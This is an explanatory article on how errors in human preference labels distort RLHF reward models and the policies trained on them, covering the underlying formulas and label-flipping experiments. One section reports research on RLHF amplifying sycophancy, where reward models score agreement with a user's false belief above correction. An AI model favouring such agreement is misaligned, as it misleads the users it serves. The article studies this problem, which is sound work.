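# How the Quality of Preference Labels Affects Reward Models and the Policies Trained on Them

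## From preference labels to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its answers. After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model can write fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. To correct this, developers show people (or another AI system) a prompt with two responses and ask which response is better. The prompt, the two responses and the label naming the better one make up a preference pair. Developers then train a reward model on many thousands of these pairs so that it can give any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly.

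Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Their labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But what the policy learns about quality through this method comes from the labels, many of which are wrong or at least open to dispute. Two people judging the same pair commonly disagree about a quarter of the time or more.

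### One pair on its way to a reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained to summarise Reddit posts and includes one comparison that the labellers found hard. The writer of the post is planning her wedding and dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries about breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. Her bridal party is also difficult to organise. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, so it covers more of the post, but it attributes to her a doubt she does not quite express. Summary B mentions only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

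The team picked this example because it was difficult, and collecting seven opinions on one pair was unusual. Labellers ordinarily read the two summaries before seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Most comparisons went to a single labeller. If the wedding pair had too, the dataset would hold only one label for it, and which summary it marked as better would have depended largely on who happened to receive the pair.

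The reward model starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the labels. As Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, set it out, the log-odds that response A beats response B equal the difference between their scores. Written as a probability:

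P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1 gives 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

Suppose the reward model currently scores A one point higher than B. If the label is A, the loss is 0.31. If the label is B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. With all seven votes in the dataset, the gap that minimises the total loss for this pair on its own is log(4/3), or about 0.29 in favour of A. With only one vote, whether the choice was close or obvious, no finite gap minimises the loss, because widening the gap in favour of the chosen response always lowers the loss a little more. Only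 the other pairs and the end of training limit the gap.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its result. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

Labellers can rank several responses instead of comparing just two. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Ranking takes less work per pair, but the pairs are not independent. A labeller who mistakenly puts the best of nine responses last gets eight pairs wrong. The team found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled these correlated pairs into one dataset, and they fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

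### From scores to a policy

The usual training method in the early work is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a second network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. If the response beats the estimate, PPO raises the probability of the words in it, and if it falls short, PPO lowers them. The method limits how far any one update can move those probabilities, which is what "proximal" refers to. The quantity that PPO maximises in Stiennon and colleagues' work is the score minus a penalty:

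R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to response y, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty (0.05 in their main runs). The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

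Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses that score above the mean become more probable, and those below it become less probable. If the reward model scores every response to a prompt two points too high, subtracting the mean removes the error. However, dividing by the standard deviation gives small and possibly meaningless differences between near-equal responses as much weight as large ones. Scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 produce the same update as 10, 8, 8 and 6.

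Best-of-n involves no further training. The original model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues tried values of n from 8 to 512. The KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 at n = 8 and only 5.2 at n = 512, so best-of-n is a fairly mild form of optimisation, although it takes a lot of computation each time it is used.

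In all of these methods, the vote on the wedding summaries affects the policy only through the reward model. The vote slightly changes the reward model's parameters, which also changes the scores of every other summary that resembles A or B.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves the reward model out. It relies on a piece of algebra: for any reward function, one can write down the policy that maximises the average of R above, and then solve that expression for the reward. The reward of a response turns out to be β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the prompt term cancel, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

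loss = −log σ( β log( π(winner | x) / π₀(winner | x) ) − β log( π(loser | x) / π₀(loser | x) ) )

Training on the wedding pair with label A therefore raises the policy's probability of writing A relative to B, measured against the starting model. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run than PPO. It also has no separate reward model to inspect, and a wrong label affects the policy directly.

### What people mean by noise

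Label noise means labels that differ from the judgement the developers wanted to capture. Shen and colleagues model it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability ε, called the flip rate. At ε = 0.5, the labels carry no information. They assume that every pair has a right label, but people use "noise" for at least four different things, including genuine differences of taste, which do not fit that assumption.

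The simplest labeling error is a slip, where an annotator who would choose A on reflection chooses B because they are tired or skimmed the post. Different annotators slip on different pairs, so adding a second and third annotator and taking the majority vote will usually correct the mistake. In Stiennon et al., researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of summaries, and about 95% of the time where they had discussed the comparisons. Some of the increase may come from colleagues deferring to each other, but it suggests that many of the original disagreements came from details that one person had missed.

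Majority voting is less effective at correcting errors that come from a lack of expertise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example from number theory. The prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not solve the problem. An annotator who does not know this can judge the answer by little except how confident it sounds, so three such annotators are not much more reliable than one. Errors of this kind are also concentrated on difficult prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) calls this instance-dependent noise and writes the error rate as a function of the example, ρ(x), instead of a single number.

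Systematic error follows a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four continuations, so they would agree 25% of the time by chance. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% (±5 points) of the time. That gap alone is weak evidence of systematic error. But Stiennon and colleagues, who followed up the project, report that its labellers liked summaries that copied text from the post, and that the resulting model produced summaries the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. More labels from the same people would only have reinforced this pattern.

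Annotators also disagree because their tastes differ. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people differ on which length they prefer. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 disputed pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of each. Factual mistakes or broken outputs played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error.

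That is probably right for open-ended chat. But the team's sample left out pairs where all the annotators had only slight preferences, and careless choices may be most common in those pairs. Sorting disagreements by cause also takes judgement, and three of the researchers reached only moderate agreement when they cross-checked 50 new examples from each dataset. Summarisation may differ from chat, because the researchers there could write down what they wanted and hold labellers to it.

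### What the published figures measure

The published numbers were calculated in different ways. Most are simple agreement rates, the share of pairs on which two people give the same label, but these differ in how they treat ties. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction-tuned models, gave half a point when one of the two annotators called a tie. The benchmark *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements per pair and compared each annotator in turn with the others.

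Zhang and colleagues report a different statistic, the quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The quadratic weighting penalises a disagreement between "A is much better" and "B is much better" far more than one between neighbouring answers. For a rough comparison, 72% agreement on a balanced choice between two options corresponds to a kappa of 0.44.

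| Data | Figure | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 72% agreement | Labellers compared with each other on the training data |
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 77% agreement | The most common label of three labellers compared with a researcher's; 72% for a single labeller |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% agreement | Labellers who produced the training data compared with each other |
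| Instruction-tuned models (*How Far Can Camels Go?*) | 72% agreement | Two annotators on 119 examples |
| Instruction following (*HREF*) | 67.0% agreement | Four annotators per pair, each compared with the rest |
| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | Weighted kappa 0.268 | Four annotators per pair, who chose a response and said how much better it was |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Three to five annotators, who scored each response from 1 to 5 |
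| HH-RLHF (Pan and colleagues) | 38.97% estimated noise | Software flagged suspicious labels; nobody rechecked them by hand |

Agreement of 72% between annotators can mean that each is wrong on about 17% of pairs, rather than 28%. Suppose every pair has one right label and each annotator independently misses it with probability ε. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². This equals 0.72 when ε is about 0.17. A majority of three such annotators would err on under 8% of pairs, and its agreement with an equally fallible researcher would be 78%, up from 72% for a single annotator. This is close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed on the pairs with enough labels to check.

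The data are consistent with annotators making mistakes, but they are equally consistent with nobody making mistakes and 17% of people sincerely preferring the other summary in each pair. They are evidence against a dataset made up only of unanimous pairs and pure toss-ups, because a majority vote on a toss-up is still a toss-up and agreement would have stayed at 72%. Real data surely contain some pairs of both kinds. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports one pair in the same Reddit data on which 22 annotators split 11 to 11, and another on which all 22 agreed. On the evenly split pair, two randomly chosen annotators disagree about half the time, and it is hard to say that either has made a mistake.

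High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either. If every annotator favours the longer response, agreement goes up and the labels get worse. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labellers, who did not take the screening test that the main group had passed, and they agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%. Measured agreement also depends on which pairs a dataset includes. The released version of HelpSteer2 excludes pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put these back before calculating their kappa.

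The 38.97% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, needs the most care. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels contradicted by a model's predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. They work with single responses, each with its own label, rather than pairs, so a decent answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled even when the label was correct. The same procedure gave 3.58% for HelpSteer, which human annotators also labelled, and 47.77% for SHP, a dataset of Reddit responses. If 47.77% were a flip rate, the SHP labels would be almost worthless. The estimates seem to reflect how predictable a label is from the text. Bad labelling makes labels less predictable, but so do close calls and differences in taste.

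The same ambiguity carries over to the reward model, because developers usually grade it against more labels of the same kind. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of their training labellers with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The labellers agreed with each other about as often, so we can't tell from these scores which mismatches are the reward model's mistakes and which are mistakes in the labels. The policy also writes responses that no labeller has compared, and the reward model can misjudge these even if every label it learned from was right. How much does a lower flip rate raise the reward model's accuracy, and how much does that improve the policy's responses?

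## What wrong labels do to the reward a model learns

Suppose that people who judged a pair carefully would choose response A with probability p, and that a fraction ε of their votes then flips at random. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped, so the observed probability is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.68, so A still gets most of the votes. Rearranging the formula gives q − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5). Flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, here reducing it from 30 percentage points to 18. The better response stays ahead as long as ε is below 0.5.

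*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which applies the same formula to recorded preferences, notes that one can identify the flip rate only if it is below 0.5. If higher rates are possible, the same votes have a second explanation. A flip rate of 0.8 on a pair where 80% of people prefer B also produces 68% for A. Even below 0.5, one can't determine the flip rate from the votes on one pair, because 68% for A could also mean that no votes were flipped and 32% of people sincerely preferred B.

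Flip rates combine by multiplying the factors 1 − 2ε, where ε is each flip rate. If 17% of the labels in a dataset are already wrong and a researcher flips 30% of all the labels at random, the new error rate is 37%, not 47%, because some of the flips correct a mistake.

### Smaller gaps between scores

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula turns log-odds into gaps between scores. When q falls from 0.8 to 0.68, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Larger gaps shrink by more, as these values for ε = 0.2 show:

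| True probability p | Observed probability q | Gap without flips | Gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A fifth of the votes go to the losing response however bad it is, so no observed gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The reward model therefore has trouble telling a poor answer from a disastrous one. Smaller gaps also give the KL penalty in PPO more weight relative to the reward, doubling it if the scores halve and β stays the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any shrinkage that affects all gaps equally, but not the extra compression of the large ones.

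Because the gaps shrink unevenly, flipped data no longer fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8. The true gap from A to C is then 2.77. After 20% of the votes are flipped, the gaps from A to B and from B to C are each about 0.75, which add up to about 1.5, but direct votes between A and C give a gap of only 1.18. No set of three scores can match all three gaps, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

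The compromise usually keeps the right order, but not always. Suppose there is also a response D that is better than A, with a true gap of 3.0 to C, and that annotators compare D only with C and never compare A with C. From their votes, the reward model scores D 1.22 above C and A 1.51 above C, so it ranks A over D, and more labels on the same pairs will not change that. If annotators compared every pair of the four responses equally often, D would rank first. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when no set of scores can reproduce the log-odds, the result of a Bradley–Terry fit depends on which pairs the annotators compared. If ε is known, some loss functions can undo the distortion.

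### The extra labels that random flips cost

Random flips leave the better response ahead, so enough labels will show which response is better. With n votes on a close pair, the share that goes to A varies around q with a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε, so the standard error has to shrink by the same factor for the lead to be as clear as it would be without flips. That takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4.

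The multiplier is higher for pairs where one response is strongly preferred, because clean votes on those pairs vary less. At p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2 it is 3.8 instead of 2.8, though such pairs need few labels anyway.

This calculation assumes that flips are independent and equally likely on every pair, that the extra labels cover the same kinds of prompts and responses, and that the model can represent the true scores. Clean labels can still disagree, since at p = 0.8 a fifth of the votes go to the worse response before any are flipped. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula differed from their noiseless counterparts. The trend with model size kept the same shape, but the paper's theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons.

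Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for DPO. They change the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average, and they prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Since the error falls with the square root of n, making up for a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. They then carry the bound over from the parameters to the average reward that the policy earns. The same correction works for a reward model, whose loss has the same form.

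Their proof assumes that the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the trainer knows ε (in practice, it is tuned by cross-validation), and that the starting model's responses vary in every feature that affects the reward. The cleanest version also assumes a log-linear policy, which amounts to training only the last layer of the language model. For neural networks in general, the bound contains a term that doesn't vanish as n grows. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, so it shows how many labels suffice, but not how many a particular model will need. I would treat the factor as a rough guide when the whole network is being trained.

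Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse the standard DPO loss and two similar ones, without correcting for flips. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new examples stays close to zero until ε gets near 0.5, then rises roughly linearly to 50%. More data pushes the point where the rise begins closer to 0.5. If the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), where γ measures how tight they are. A model can therefore lose much of its margin but little accuracy, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped.

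Extra labels help only if the model averages over them instead of memorising each one. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with eight data points that each have a one-in-four chance of getting the wrong label. With eight training labels, a classifier that fits every label reproduces the mistakes and is right on only 75% of the points. With 32 labels, a classifier can match at most 75% of them, and one that does so gets every point right.

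Most preference pairs have only one label, so a reward model can average out flipped labels only by treating similar pairs alike. A large network trained for long enough can memorise them instead. Im and Li's guarantee applies to short training runs, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

### When the error rate depends on the pair

When noise is instance-dependent, Pan and colleagues' ρ(x) replaces ε, and the observed probability for pair x is ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))p. The better response still gets most of the votes on every pair where ρ(x) is below 0.5.

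Mistakes that fall mainly on near-ties may do less damage than uniform flips. Im and Li also study annotators who choose the better response with probability σ(gap/ω), where a larger ω means more hesitation. At ω = 2, all the log-odds are half what they are at ω = 1, where votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. This is equivalent to flipping 25% of the ω = 1 votes on the closest pairs but only about 10% on pairs with a gap of 4. The formula still fits exactly, with every score halved, so the distortion that ranked A above D can't occur.

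The damage is worse where ρ(x) exceeds 0.5, which can happen on questions beyond the annotators' expertise, such as the number theory prompt. Pan and colleagues show that the expected training loss on an example is a weighted average of the loss against the true label, with weight 1 − ρ(x), and the loss against wrong labels, with weight ρ(x). Above 0.5, wrong labels carry more weight, and collecting more votes only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

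An average flip rate can hide a group of pairs whose labels are mostly wrong. Suppose annotators err on 10% of their votes for nine-tenths of the pairs and on 60% for the rest, which averages 15%. If that rate were uniform, enough data would overcome it, but here more votes on the error-prone tenth would only reinforce the wrong ranking. Im and Li suggest that their theorem should still hold with the average rate when each example has its own flip probability. That seems safe only if the error-prone examples are scattered among the others. If they are all about advanced mathematics, the model has no similar pairs with mostly correct labels to learn from.

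Even when every ρ(x) is below 0.5, the standard loss doesn't guarantee the right result. A model that can't fit each pair separately has to accept errors on some pairs to avoid errors on others, and uneven noise can change which errors it accepts. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a study of reward learning for simulated vehicles and robots, Muslimani, Du and colleagues prove that a loss keeps the same optimum under such noise if it is symmetric, meaning that the losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same number. The Bradley–Terry loss isn't symmetric, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Existing denoising methods also identify uniform flips more easily than errors that depend on features of the pair, according to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

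### Why more data doesn't remove a bias

Take two answers to the same question. The shorter one is better by 0.3 points, so careful judges would choose it 57% of the time. Now compare two groups of annotators. The first group has no bias, but 20% of its votes flip at random, which leaves the shorter answer with 54%. The second group never slips but gives the longer answer an unearned bonus of 0.5 points. The shorter answer then trails by 0.2 and gets 45% of the votes. The table gives the chance that the better, shorter answer wins a majority:

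| Votes on the pair | 20% random flips | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 45% |
| 101 | 82% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The two groups look much alike with a single vote, but with a thousand votes the first is almost certain to be right and the second almost certain to be wrong. The same thing happens when the votes are spread over many similar pairs, because the reward model can learn "quality plus half a point for the longer answer". That rule fits the biased votes perfectly, so neither the loss nor a check of the Bradley–Terry formula would reveal the bias. The model ranks a pair wrongly only when the shorter answer is better by less than half a point, so it can still rank obvious cases correctly.

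*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate of how closely human preference labels follow response length. A language model that applied a rule of preferring the longer response reproduced 57.1% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the preference is a mistake.

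In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a bias persists even with unlimited data. They study prompts in which the user states a false belief, and compare responses that agree with the user against responses that correct the mistake. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preferences, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when the average log-odds in these comparisons favour agreement. Agreement can therefore win most of the comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose it wins 55% of the votes on each of nine pairs and 5% on a tenth. The log-odds for the nine pairs add up to 1.81 and those for the tenth are −2.94, so the reward favours correction on average.

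They also tested public reward models on factual questions, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. In their theory, such a preference comes from the annotators, but the experiment measured only the finished reward models. Some of the models may have developed the preference through errors in generalising instead.

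Annotators' working conditions can also bias their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose judgement shifts under prolonged stress. Shifts that are independent and centred on a stable preference act like extra noise and average out, but shifts that persistently favour one kind of response survive aggregation, even when the annotators never influence each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured such a shift.

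Systematic errors don't always do more harm than random noise, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that when reward models were trained on graded labels, shifting the labels systematically along their scale left average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise. Making half of the labels arbitrary lowered it to 75.7%. A plausible reason is that a general shift of the scale, unlike a preference for length, isn't tied to any property of the responses, so the reward model has no false rule to learn from it.

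### Errors in the test labels

Flips in the held-out labels distort the reward model's measured accuracy too. If the test labels have a flip rate ε, a reward model that is right on a fraction a of pairs matches them when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

By the flip formula, when a quarter of the labels are flipped (ε = 0.25), a reward model that is right 85% of the time scores 67.5% against those labels, and a perfect one scores 75%. Chen and colleagues prove that 1 − ε is the highest expected accuracy any classifier can achieve against such labels, and that a classifier that approaches this limit also approaches perfect accuracy on the true labels.

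The better model therefore still scores higher when the test set contains random errors, but by a smaller margin. If a second model is right 80% of the time, it scores 65%, and a real difference of 5 points shrinks to 2.5. When both models judge the same pairs, detecting the difference takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many test pairs, which is four times as many here. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 noisy test labels, there is a 99% probability that the measured score will exceed the classifier's long-run score on such labels by no more than 4.8 points. At a flip rate of 25%, 4.8 points of measured accuracy correspond to 9.6 points of true accuracy.

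The formula can also estimate a model's true accuracy from its measured accuracy. If independent mistakes explain all the disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers, their flip rate was about 16%, and the reward models, which had a measured accuracy of 72.4%, were right on about 83% of pairs. If many of the disagreements were matters of taste, the 83% estimate doesn't hold, because those pairs have no correct label.

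The correction also fails if the reward model shares the labellers' mistakes. A model that has learned to prefer longer answers gets credit for that preference whenever the test labels have the same bias. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a paper on length bias, warns that a biased reward model can look nearly perfect on a held-out set for this reason. Removing the bias can also lower the measured accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that weakened the link between reward and length but also reduced preference accuracy. The methods might have discarded real information about quality, or the models might have stopped copying the labellers' mistakes. Accuracy on the same kind of labels can't show which explanation is right.

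If the labels are wrong more often in one direction than the other, a single ε can't describe the errors. For an AI judge that marks responses as failures or not, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) models the expected share marked as failures as the judge's false positive rate plus the true failure rate multiplied by the difference between the judge's true and false positive rates. Estimating the judge's true and false positive rates takes a small set of examples with trusted labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that comparing two models is easier to get wrong than grading one, because a correction that holds for the first may not hold for the second. The same caution applies to comparing two reward models if only one prefers long answers.

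## Experiments that flip labels at random

If the theory is right, random flips should shrink the gap between two responses' scores but rarely change which score is higher. Researchers test this by flipping a known share of a dataset's labels, training a new reward model on the result, and checking the model on pairs whose labels they didn't flip.

### Four datasets with 30% of the labels flipped

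Shen and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used HH-RLHF and three other public datasets: UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI system; LMSYS, which contains votes by Chatbot Arena users; and SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. The table gives each model's accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped, as a percentage of the best accuracy that model reached on the same dataset.

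| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages understate the harm from flipped labels, because a reward model that guesses is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing would still achieve 71% of that peak. Keeping 95% of the peak leaves an accuracy of 66.5%, which preserves most of the model's 20-point advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% leaves 55.2%, or only about a quarter of the advantage.

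The 78.9% comes from Llama 2 on HH-RLHF. The chat version kept 92.7%, probably because its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset. It could rank many of the pairs correctly before it saw any flipped labels.

Flipping labels also seems to have reduced accuracy on HH-RLHF more than the previous section's estimate of the extra data required would suggest. By that estimate, a model trained with 30% of labels flipped needs 6.25 times as many labels, so the flips should do about as much damage as discarding 84% of the data. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset. If flips only reduced the effective amount of data, the models should have kept roughly 95% of their accuracy, but none of them did. Memorisation of individual flipped labels could explain the shortfall, especially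 in the 7-billion-parameter base model.

### Confidence falls before accuracy does

Shen and colleagues explain the stable accuracy by looking at the probability the reward model gives to the labelled winner. These probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels, which the flip formula predicts. Accuracy can stay stable despite this shift because it counts predictions of 0.66 and 0.9 as equally correct.

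The probabilities fell faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have contained more noise from the start.

They also measured the expected calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. They sorted predictions into bins, compared the average predicted chance of winning in each bin with the share of responses that had won, and averaged the differences. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 at a flip rate of 30%. The original model was overconfident, and training on flipped labels made its predictions less extreme. The lower error doesn't make it a better reward model, because each pair enters the calculation in both orders. A model that predicted 50% every time would therefore have a calibration error of zero, even though it couldn't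 tell which response was better.

Wu (2026) later measured the gaps between scores directly in *Aligning to Illusions*. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models at each rate: DeBERTa, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion. At a flip rate of 10%, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% at a flip rate of 30%, and reached 50% only when half the labels were flipped. But the average gap between the winner's and loser's scores halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

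For a model that fits the log-odds exactly, the flip formula puts the halving point at 25% or below, but Gemma's comes later. This may be because training ended before Gemma's scores had grown as far apart as the original labels allowed, so it had less margin to lose.

A small drop in accuracy can also hide many reversed preferences. Wu reports that 11% of the model's preferences reversed at a flip rate of 10%. If accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would happen without any flipped labels, since two training runs on the same data never agree completely. Wu's statistical tests could detect a flip rate of 10% by comparing several training runs, but they require a model trained on labels known to be clean, which developers seldom have.

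Even with half the labels flipped, the reward model's scores were not random. Their correlation with response length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels, though the comparison is rough because Wu used a different correlation coefficient for each. Labels with half flipped at random can't favour longer responses on average, so this tendency must come from the network itself or from chance patterns in the training data.

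Wu also used the reward models trained on flipped labels for best-of-n selection, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and graded the selected responses with the model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. But the score that each model trained on flipped labels gave to the response it selected still rose with the number of candidates, so selection would have appeared to work if judged by those scores alone. The grading model was also trained on HH-RLHF, so this experiment measures only the harm from the added flips, not from mistakes already in the dataset.

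### Arbitrary labels do less damage than flipped ones

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces labels with random ones instead of reversing them. It trains the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), and draws each replacement at random from the seven levels. Three of the levels favour the better response, three favour the worse one, and one is a tie. Replacing half of the labels therefore leaves about 21% of all labels favouring the worse response and another 7% as accidental ties.

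If a tie counts as half an error, replacing a share of the labels is equivalent to flipping half that share. This conversion ignores the damage to information about how much better one response is than the other, but it makes the results of *Beyond Binary Preferences* roughly comparable to those of the other experiments. The accuracy figures are averages on RewardBench.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | Accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept | Share of advantage over guessing kept |
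|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 95% | 89% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 90% | 75% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 86% | 65% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 63% | 9% |

When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of labels, their models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their accuracy. The newer model kept 86–90% at the two closest flip rates, 25% and 37.5%, which is near the middle of that range. It doesn't look much more robust than the older models, although the two experiments used different training data and tests.

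With 25% of labels replaced, accuracy on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, was 65.5%, compared with 65.4% without noise. On RewardBench, accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The paper describes performance at this noise level as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench.

The damage was also uneven across types of question. With half the labels replaced, RewardBench accuracy changed as follows:

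| Category | Clean labels | Half replaced | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80.4% | 61.9% | −18.5 |
| Chat Hard | 72.8% | 63.6% | −9.2 |
| Chat | 94.1% | 89.4% | −4.7 |
| Safety | 89.7% | 87.8% | −1.9 |

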